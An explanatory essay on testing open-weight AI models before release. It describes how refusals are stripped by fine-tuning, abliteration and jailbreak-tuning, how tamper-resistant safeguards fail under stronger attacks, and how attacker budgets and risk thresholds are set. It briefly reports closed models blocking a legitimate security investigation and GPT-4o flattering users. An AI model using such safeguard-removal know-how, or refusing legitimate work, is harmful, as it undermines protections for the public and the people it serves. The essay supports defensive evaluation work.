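# Testing open-weight AI models before release, when flaws cannot be patched afterwards

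## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. By contrast, people use Anthropic's Claude through a service, and the company keeps control of the weights. Developers of both kinds look for flaws before release, but only those who keep the weights can still fix a model that people are already using. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot change those copies, monitor their use or recall them.

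### Weights, downloads and hosted services

Weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training adjusts them little by little until the model gives useful output. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines those with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a likely next piece of text, then repeats the process for the piece after that. Anyone with the weights file and a powerful enough computer can therefore run the model. Developers usually don't release the training data or training code. For this reason, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source".

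Access to a model comes in degrees, and Bengio and colleagues give an example of each. Google kept its Flamingo model for internal use. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through its own application. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model, and OpenAI also lets customers adapt GPT-5 to their own needs. Users of Midjourney, Claude 4 and GPT-5 send inputs and receive outputs, while the weights stay under the provider's control. By contrast, OpenAI's help pages explain that people can use gpt-oss by downloading its files from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and running them with common software on their own machine or a rented one. OpenAI also supplies guides to altering the model.

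Developers have reasons to publish weights. Researchers can study models they could not afford to train, hospitals can keep patients' data on their own premises, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model built for English. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, defended open weights in a July 2026 letter, arguing that openness lets more people discover and fix vulnerabilities, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That same summer, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, because the closed models it tried first blocked the work as a suspected attack. In response to the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

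A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. Most developers, open or closed, train their models to refuse certain requests, which builds a safeguard into the weights. Hosted providers add safeguards outside the weights, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and staff who look for signs of abuse. Developers test safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking the system themselves, or hiring others to do it, to find its failures before anyone else does. Red-teamers often look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard found a jailbreak for Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi 2.6 and, after a week's work, got the model to give instructions for bombs and chemical weapons.

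Someone who has a model's weights can change the model itself instead of relying on clever wording. One way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. A law firm might do this to get better contract drafts, but the same technique can teach a model to stop refusing requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that this takes a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes. Others edit the weights directly to remove the refusals, a practice known as abliteration. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, so a person who wants a model without refusals doesn't have to make one, though the count doesn't show how well these models work or what people do with them.

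### One flaw in two settings

In a hypothetical case, a company releases a chat model that it has trained to refuse requests for fraudulent letters, such as a fake bank notice. Three weeks later, someone discovers that the model writes such letters if the request is disguised in a certain way, and posts the trick on a forum.

Suppose first that the company runs the model on its own servers. Every request passes through them, so staff can search the logs for the disguise, see who has used it, and close the accounts of people who were after fraud letters. They can also add a filter that recognises the disguise and blocks it. Given more time, they can train the model on examples of the disguise until it refuses, then load the new weights onto the servers. Customers don't need to do anything, because their next question goes to the repaired model.

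Providers have taken each of these steps. After Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b four months later. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written, and OpenAI could not replace those copies with an earlier version.

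Repairs to hosted models often fail. People find new ways to disguise their requests, and banned users open new accounts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an *International AI Safety Report* update on technical safeguards that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past the defences of leading models about half the time. But the provider can see when a repair fails and try another.

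Suppose the company had published the weights. It may take longer to learn of the trick, because users' requests don't pass through its machines. It can then publish a warning and a filter for others to install, and release a corrected model alongside the old one. A bank that runs the model in its customer service will probably adopt these fixes, but the fraudster will keep his old copy, on which the trick will work as well next year as it does today. The research group FAR.AI makes this point in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of a DeepSeek model. If the company had shipped a filter with the weights, the fraudster would not run it. Casper and colleagues call such outside tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

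The company might ask Hugging Face to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual users, who will not look for another source. It does not stop determined users, because other people have already stored and reposted the files. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. Products that other firms have built on a flawed model also inherit the flaw, and keep it until each firm hears of the correction and decides to adopt it.

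Flaws can therefore still be repaired after a model's weights are published, but users decide whether to apply the repairs. Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote in a joint paper in October 2026 that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". They advise organisations running such models to work out which controls they need and supply them, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). This is sound advice for a company with customers to protect, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it has no reason to follow it.

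*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this contrast makes hosted models look safer than they are. Many providers sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to strip the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, just as they stripped them from Meta's downloadable Llama-2. On that evidence, keeping the weights private is not enough to preserve a model's refusals. But broken safeguards are still easier to address on a hosted model. A provider that catches customers removing refusals can inspect their training files, reject the job or close the service. It has none of these options once someone has downloaded the weights.

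### Behaviour as shipped, and capability that others can draw out

The fraudster in the invented case did not need the forum's trick for disguising his request. With the weights on his own machine, he could have fine-tuned the model to stop refusing and asked for the letters directly. Even if the company's testers had found the trick a month before release and trained the model to recognize it, they would have hindered him very little.

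Testing a model as shipped for unwanted behaviour still helps those who run it unaltered, such as a bank that uses it for a public chatbot. People who try to trick the chatbot can only type messages to it, without access to the weights it runs on. It therefore matters a great deal to the bank, and to everyone else who runs the unaltered model, whether it resists jailbreaks, flatters people in distress or leaks private information.

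Tests for dangerous capability measure how much help someone could get from a model if they had its weights and were willing to alter them. The result matters little for fraud letters, since any competent language model can write one, but for biological weapons it determines nearly all of how much the model adds to the risk. A model that knows nothing useful about the subject is of little help to an attacker, even if it answers every question. If the model knows a lot but refuses to answer, an attacker can remove the refusals by training it on a few dozen examples.

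Developers used to report mainly on refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a study that accompanied gpt-oss, cites Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, two earlier open-weight releases whose developers estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. The study objects that such tests examine only the released version, while a determined attacker will use a different one. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss in two ways. It first found that the default model fell below the level the company calls "High" in biology and chemistry, in hacking and in AI self-improvement. It then trained a copy to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and chemistry and in hacking, a method known as malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI concluded that this copy also stayed below "High", according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company's own advisory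 group reviewed that conclusion.

Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, permission to offer a model through its website or API no longer implies permission to publish the weights, and staff will test candidates for download with the hosted service's protections switched off (Exame, *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas*, 2026). This is the smaller part of the job, because it tests the model with its trained refusals still in place, not after someone has retrained it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers should also consider the variants people may produce by fine-tuning the model, cutting parts out of the network, compressing it or merging it with another model. Current safeguards typically fail in at least one of these variants.

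Testing should give more attention to capability than to refusals, mainly because missing knowledge is harder to restore than refusals are to remove. To restore it, an attacker has to find the right data, pay for the training and know enough to judge the result. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added later. Casper and colleagues, however, cite mixed results. Such filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology in some experiments but achieved little in a test on gpt-oss. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make the work onerous. Capability testing therefore estimates how much money, effort and expertise an attacker would need to misuse the model, and the developer has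 to decide whether that requirement is high enough.

The developer of an open-weight model has to make its decisions before the freeze, the point after which nobody changes the weights that will be released. Until then it can retrain, filter the data again or start over, much as a hosted provider can. Afterwards it can only give advice and offer new versions. Hosted providers learn a good deal from the public. Outsiders caught the problem with GPT-4o, for example, when the update was already in use. For work done before the freeze to replace the repairs that publication rules out, testers of an open-weight model would have to catch similar problems with fewer people and in less time, and the corrections would have to be in the weights and survive users' attempts to remove them. Where no correction would survive, testers would have to discover the danger early enough for the developer to withhold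 the weights.

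## Choosing the attacker to simulate and the result that stops a release

Before testing whether a model is too dangerous to publish, a developer has to decide how much money, skill, data and computing power the simulated attacker has, and which test result would make the developer withhold the weights. A model may be harmless in the hands of a student with one graphics chip and dangerous in the hands of a funded laboratory, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which attacker the testers simulated. A company that sees the score before deciding what score is too high makes that decision with an expensive, finished model ready to ship, which gives it a strong incentive to call the result acceptable. Outsiders can detect this only if they know what the threshold was. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, complained about thresholds the company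 had not disclosed.

### Four kinds of attacker

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers have a single machine and use public software to fine-tune or edit the model. Professional teams have engineers who can retrain all the weights and build the retrained model into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks using other software. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model.

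A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. The skill required to alter a model therefore protects the public only until one skilled person shares an altered version. A tester who treats the tiers separately and focuses mostly on ordinary users, who are by far the most numerous but can do the least, would underestimate this risk.

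People do share altered models. Hugging Face hosts thousands of abliterated models, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. Researchers have also found variants that someone fine-tuned for malicious tasks. But most of the shared models are abliterated ones, which are good evidence that people republish models without refusals and weaker evidence about what the top tier would share. A hobbyist who removes refusals has little to lose by posting the result, while a state that has trained a model on secret weapons data has good reason to keep it.

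### Two budgets

Suppose a skilled developer wants to alter Inkling-Small, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines. A compressed version fits on a single Nvidia B300, a data-centre chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Rental prices vary between providers, but at an assumed $5 per chip per hour, ten hours of fine-tuning on one chip would cost $50, and twenty such attempts would cost $1,000.

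A professional team that wants to alter Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 needs a far larger budget. The model's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration of 64 or more chips for running it. Renting 64 chips for 30 days uses 46,080 chip-hours, which would cost $230,400 at the same assumed price. Four engineers at an assumed $15,000 a month each would add $360,000 over six months, for a total of about $590,000.

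These sums are rough. Mozilla's configuration is for running the model, and fine-tuning usually takes more memory. But vLLM, a common program for running models, requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and renting only eight would reduce the month's rent to $28,800 at the same rate. The difference between the two attackers is still very large. With 64 chips, the team uses about 4,600 times as many chip-hours as the lone developer does in one run.

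A company that gives its simulated attacker $1,000 is testing its model against hobbyists. That may be enough for a small model but not for a large one, partly because the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them grows with scale, according to evidence cited in the framework. Half a million dollars is also a modest sum for a government or a large criminal group. Under the framework, developers should therefore measure what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights. OpenAI took a similar view when it used its own training systems to attack gpt-oss.

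Ordinary users who download a stripped copy of Kimi K3 don't have to do the fine-tuning themselves, but they still need the chips to run it. Mozilla describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. The framework concludes that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That should only partly reassure developers, because ordinary users don't need their own chips if somebody else hosts the stripped model.

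### Risk compared with what, and with when

Once the testers have measured what their attacker can do with the model, the developer has to decide whether the risk is too high to release it. That risk can be measured as absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If a model gives an attacker detailed help that he could get just as easily from a search engine, its absolute risk may be high even though its marginal risk is close to zero.

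Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) were early advocates of judging open models by marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing alternatives. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus in favour of this approach, with closed models and other technologies counted among the alternatives. Judging models this way avoids blaming a new model for dangers that already existed.

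OpenAI judged gpt-oss against an absolute standard and found that its maliciously fine-tuned copy stayed below "High". It also applied a marginal standard, whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and concluded that it would not. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* still acknowledges that the release might add a small amount of new capability relevant to biological weapons.

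How much a new model adds to what attackers can already do depends heavily on the models chosen for comparison. A closed model is a fair baseline only to the extent that attackers can get dangerous help from it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable at hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. V4-Pro therefore added nothing new to what closed models could do, but it lacks the filters and account bans that restrict attackers who use Claude. Other open models make a better comparison, provided that the testers fine-tune those as well. Otherwise the other models will still refuse requests that the new one has been fine-tuned to answer, and the comparison will overstate what the new one adds.

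Small increases can also add up. Suppose the best open model scores 42 out of 100 on a test of help with some dangerous laboratory task, and experts agree that a score of 60 would put the task within reach of far too many people. Every developer promises to publish a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model at the time, with both models tested after malicious fine-tuning. Five releases follow, perhaps from five companies, with scores of 46, 50, 54, 58 and 62. Every developer keeps its promise, since each release adds only 4 points, but the fifth release exceeds 60.

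The rule fails because each release raises the baseline for the next. If the developers had kept comparing their models with the original 42, the second release would have failed because it is 8 points higher. A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the fifth. The framework warns of this accumulation and says developers should periodically review whether the trend has shifted the right threshold for release. A company can't do that review well by looking only at its own models.

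A fixed limit can lead to poor decisions too. If a rival has already published a model that scores 65, a company that holds back its own at 62 gives up the benefits of release and protects hardly anyone. It would be reasonable to let a developer exceed the limit in that case if it can show that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, at a similar price and without being watched. This is hard to show. The US telecommunications agency NTIA called quantifying marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" in its 2024 report on open models, and the framework says that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. That difficulty counts against release if the developer starts from an absolute limit. If marginal risk is the only test, a developer can too easily treat the lack of a measured increase as proof that there was none.

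### Green, yellow and red

The framework uses these judgements to sort models into three zones. A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model itself and for the versions others may make of it, including uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned ones. Its developer can publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems.

In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the platforms that host the files take extra measures. Identity checks and filters, the usual measures for a closed model, do not work on downloaded weights. Under the framework, the developer can instead give access to vetted researchers, offer the model through an API while it evaluates releasing the weights, or widen access in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

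A model is in the red zone if it crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, in an area such as hacking, biological weapons or large-scale manipulation. The developer suspends or postpones release until it has re-evaluated the model. If the developer discovers only after publication that a model is in this zone, it has to rely on hosting platforms and others to limit the damage.

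Under the framework, the lines between the zones should sit lower for open weights, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted model may be enough to block an open release. A hosted provider's safeguards reduce some of the risk, whereas an open release reaches all four tiers of attacker at once. The framework also accounts for how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance whether companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. The same model might therefore be acceptable in one year and too dangerous in a later one, or the reverse.

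Setting a lower threshold for open models may count the same danger twice. A closed model may be scored as customers use it, with its refusals and filters working. If testers have removed the open model's safeguards and retrained it, its score already includes much of the extra danger that the lower threshold is meant to cover. Some margin is still justified, because more people will try to misuse the model, nobody will be watching them, and they may find techniques that the testers didn't have. But a developer should say which version of the model its threshold applies to. The framework leaves the size of the margin to an overall judgement, and says thresholds might rise over time as outsiders find threats and build defences.

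It also bases the amount of testing on how a release compares with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, releases level with them should get standardised tests, and releases well below them should get lighter measures. The standard for releases level with closed models looks too lenient. Casper and colleagues note that the makers of closed models have reported approaching critical levels of risk, so an open model that equals theirs may be very dangerous without the protections that closed models have.

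Z.AI publishes the kind of model these rules would govern, so it has practical knowledge of such releases and a commercial interest in where the thresholds are set. The framework presents the company's own handling of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Its call for lower thresholds is more persuasive because Z.AI would have to meet them, but the framework gives no figure for the margin, so it is hard to hold anyone to the commitment.

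### How many developers report such tests

Experts broadly agree that developers should test the altered model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that judging the worst case for open weights requires analysing the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. However, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

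*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026) looks at the field more systematically. It argues that developers still rely on evaluation practices designed largely for closed models, which miss risks peculiar to open ones. It proposes four approaches to what it calls proportional evaluation, numbered PE1 to PE4. It recommends that developers simulate tampering, give auditors the weights and internal states, compare the model with existing alternatives, and repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, design, tools or form of release changes materially. The framework cites the paper to support designing tests specifically for open releases.

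Paskov and colleagues then reviewed the evaluation practices behind 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. A family is a group of related models, such as a large version and a small one. Only one family met all four of PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

However, the count gives every family equal weight. A small model far behind the frontier may not need an elaborate simulation of a funded attacker, and the framework itself would require little for such a model. A count of only the families near the frontier would be a better measure of the danger than the total of 37.

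Reviewers who rely on published documents also cannot tell whether an unreported test was ever run. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes this point about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. Both companies may have tested their models privately and judged them safe. A developer can have decent reasons not to report a test, since a detailed account of how testers made a model dangerous could help someone do it again. But it could withhold the method and still publish the attacker's budget, the threshold it set beforehand and whether the model stayed below it. A bank choosing a model, or a government deciding whether to worry about one, needs published results to take the test into account.

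The review of 37 released model families also leaves out any model that a company fine-tuned as a test, found too dangerous and did not release. It may therefore miss some of the cases in which testing worked best, and it cannot show how many there were.

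## Testing built-in safeguards with full access to the weights

Once a developer has decided which attacker to simulate, it can give its testers everything that attacker will have after publication. That includes the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes between receiving a text and answering it. This is called white-box testing. The testers alter a copy of the model, then check whether it still refuses dangerous requests, or still lacks the dangerous knowledge the developer tried to remove. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much alteration it can survive.

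### What each class of test measures, and what it costs

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared how much computation eleven attacks on versions of one small model required by counting forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs the model once from input to output. A backward pass works back from the output to calculate which changes would bring the model closer to a chosen answer.

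Testers who use optimised inputs leave the model unchanged and have a program search for text that gets past its safeguards. The result matters most to people who run the unaltered model. With the weights, the program can calculate which changes to the text are worth trying, but the search is still slow. The most compute-intensive search took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes.

Other tests change the model's activations while it runs. They can reveal knowledge that remains in the model but that its training keeps out of its answers. Che and colleagues needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes for each such test.

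Edits to the weights, such as abliteration, need no training. Testers can use them to check whether refusals depend on a small part of the model that someone can remove without damaging the rest. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that edited models answered harmless trivia questions about as well as the originals, while models that had lost their safeguards through fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points worse. A tester who only fine-tunes may therefore underestimate how useful a model without safeguards would be.

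Testers can train a model further to measure how many examples and how many steps (adjustments of the weights) a safeguard withstands. Che and colleagues report that this training took 1 to 16 forward and backward passes, although their list of settings includes some runs of 25 and 50 steps. Testers should train on harmless data as well as harmful data, because Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. A law firm that fine-tunes its model to draft better contracts could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

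Compression can cause the same kind of accident. People often remove a model's less important weights (pruning) or store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Testers compress a copy to check whether its safeguards still work. The pruning test took 224 forward passes. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody had yet studied pruning, reduced precision or model merging as deliberate attacks on safeguards designed to resist tampering.

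The number of passes is only a rough measure of the computing required. Longer texts take more computing per pass, and the count leaves out the search for settings that work, which can take dozens of runs.

### Why attacks on the input give only a lower bound

Suppose testers score each answer for harmfulness, and h(x) is the score of the answer to input x. If they try a set of inputs T out of all possible inputs X, then

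max h(x) over T ≤ max h(x) over X.

The worst answer testers find may be much milder than the worst answer the model would give. Testers can't try every possible input. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are roughly 10^102 possible inputs of just 20 tokens. That is far more than the number of particles in the known universe, as Che and colleagues point out for modern models generally. Even testing every possible input would cover only the version the developer released, which an attacker with the weights can change.

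To see how much difference this makes, Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, and tried to remove its knowledge of biology that could help with weapons. They used eight methods of unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove particular knowledge. They kept eight versions from each method and added one model that another team had published, for a total of 65. They tested each model's knowledge before and after five input attacks and six tampering attacks, using WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

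The original model scored 70%. Representation rerouting, one of the eight methods, brought the score down to 26%, and the best input attack raised it only to 28%. The best tampering attack brought it back to 66%, so a developer that tried only input attacks could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that the knowledge was gone. For six of the other seven methods, tampering restored the score to between 57% and 71%. A single step of fine-tuning added more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

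The exception was TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, which held the score to 36%. Che and colleagues also measured what each method cost the model in general ability:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP-Bio − fall in general ability) ÷ (original WMDP-Bio − chance).

For representation rerouting, the score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96. TAR reduced dangerous knowledge nearly as much, by 0.42, but general ability fell by 0.38, so its score was only 0.09. The TAR models often produced text that was not fluent, so few people would want to use them, however well they resisted attack.

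Testers can also use fine-tuning to estimate how well a model would withstand input attacks they haven't thought of. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack. Staff at the UK's AISI then contributed an attack that they kept secret from the researchers working on the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65. A model that withstands fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand most input attacks, but this evidence comes from variants of one small model. A fine-tuning test also gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, since a better-chosen run might have recovered more.

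### How the gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the safety gap, the dangerous capability a model gains when it loses its safeguards, in the Llama-3 family (1 billion to 405 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They estimated dangerous capability by multiplying the share of dangerous requests a model complied with by its accuracy on the WMDP questions, which are individually harmless. A direct test would need realistic weapons questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish.

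Llama-3's accuracy on biology rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and hardly changed when the researchers removed the safeguards. But removing them raised compliance with dangerous requests from less than 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%.

Suppose that stripping out refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model. The smallest model's score then rises by about 0.50, from roughly 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's by about 0.77, from roughly 0.04 to 0.81. The attacker removed refusals equally well from both, so the larger increase comes from the large model's greater knowledge. A developer that tested only the shipped versions would have seen scores stay roughly level as model size increased, except for one 70-billion-weight Llama that complied more often than the rest.

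These figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. If a model is worse at dangerous questions than at their harmless stand-ins, the product overstates the danger. The team also had only eight Nvidia H100 chips, so they had to fine-tune a compressed copy of the largest Llama and could not edit its weights to remove refusals.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could try to train a model that is hard to retrain. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR for this purpose. Their method starts from a model that already has some safeguard, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and looks at how the attacked model behaves. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Training minimises

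λ₁ × (average loss of safety after simulated attacks) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two goals. How the designers measure the loss of safety matters a great deal. With one measure, the model disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. With another, it eventually disrupted the whole simulated run.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some they added because those attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning while the model kept its ordinary abilities.

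Later in 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, this work showed that small differences in an attack's settings could remove safeguards that were supposed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues also cite it for the finding that defences that do withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency, a problem Che's team also encountered.

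Casper and colleagues write that designers of defences now often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred steps. Part of that difference comes from the units, because one step usually uses several examples. At 8 examples per step, 300 steps use 2,400 examples. This can't account for the claims in the tens of thousands unless the outside testers used many more examples per step.

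Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings, about 7,560 runs in total. They scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. They kept the highest compliance score among runs that lowered the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, one attack lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro result from 59% to 18%, and a model this badly damaged may agree to any request without being able to give useful help.

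All 21 models reached scores above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended version. Larger models were no more resistant. Under one fine-tuning attack, the 70-billion-weight Llama-3 reached 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version 0.83.

Stephen Casper co-wrote Che's study, *TamperBench* and the survey of open problems, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate teams would be. Still, the toolkit behind *TamperBench* is public, so any designer who thinks the result is unfair can run the same attacks.

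### How the choice of attack decides the verdict

Several defences were designed to resist weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. They tuned the settings of one defence, Booster, to resist this attack. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. In this invented example, the developer publishes the model only if the score stays below 0.30.

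| Fine-tuning attack | Score without Booster | Score with tuned Booster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 0.56 | 0.07 | Publish |
| Full strength | 0.81 | At least 0.82 | Withhold |

A developer that ran only the weakened attack could truthfully report that Booster had cut the score by almost nine-tenths, but the full-strength attack reverses the decision. Averaging the results would hide this. Ten weak attacks at 0.07 and one strong attack at 0.82 average about 0.14, well below the limit. Because an attacker needs only one attack that works, the limit should apply to the highest score.

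The weakened attack is still worth running because it resembles what happens when a company customises a model with data that contains a few bad examples. The tuned defence would help in that case. But the weakened attack doesn't resemble what someone would do if they set out to remove the safeguards.

Testers can also get a misleadingly good result by accident. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are set by a starting number called the random seed. Suppose an attack succeeds with one seed in five. An attacker can keep trying seeds until one works, but a tester who tries only three has a 51% chance (0.8³) of seeing no success. With twenty seeds, that chance falls to about 1%.

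The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects the result. An attack barely changes the model if the rate is too low and ruins the model if it is too high. A safeguard that survives at one rate may fail at another, so both *TamperBench* and the Safety Gap Toolkit search through settings automatically. *TamperBench* runs 40 trials for each of nine attacks, or 360 runs per model. That is manageable for a model with 8 billion weights but takes a great deal of compute for one with a trillion, which makes it tempting to skip the search on the largest models, where it matters most.

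A fixed list of attacks is also a weakness, because designers can end up building a defence that beats the list. Casper and colleagues note that each defence trained under simulated attack has faced only a narrow class of attacks, and that measures which hold against some kinds of tampering fail against others. Some attacks add little information. In Che's experiment, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in results across the 65 models. However, fine-tuning on harmful data was distinct from the other attacks, so a long list without it would still miss the main danger. In *TamperBench*, the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models was a version of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. Leaving it out would have lowered the worst score for those models, though perhaps not by much, since it averaged 0.84 and ordinary full fine-tuning averaged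 0.82.

A list of attacks leaves out those that someone could design after studying how a particular defence works. Tamirisa and colleagues did some of this when they added attacks that had broken earlier versions of TAR. But people who have spent months on a defence have little reason to keep attacking it once it withstands their attempts. AISI's part in Che's study is a better example to follow, because the attackers knew something that the defenders didn't. A developer could copy it cheaply by having one team build the safeguard and rewarding another for breaking it.

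### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that already has dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead filter that knowledge out of the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) calls such filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

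Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered material related to biological threats out of the pretraining data in several stages, trained models on what was left, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, report that the filtered models remained ignorant of the subject through thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Outside testers report that the best defences added after pretraining last only several hundred steps, although the figure for filtering comes from the people who built the filter.

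Thousands of steps may not be much of an obstacle, since Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack could take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear how much the need for suitable training data would slow an attacker down.

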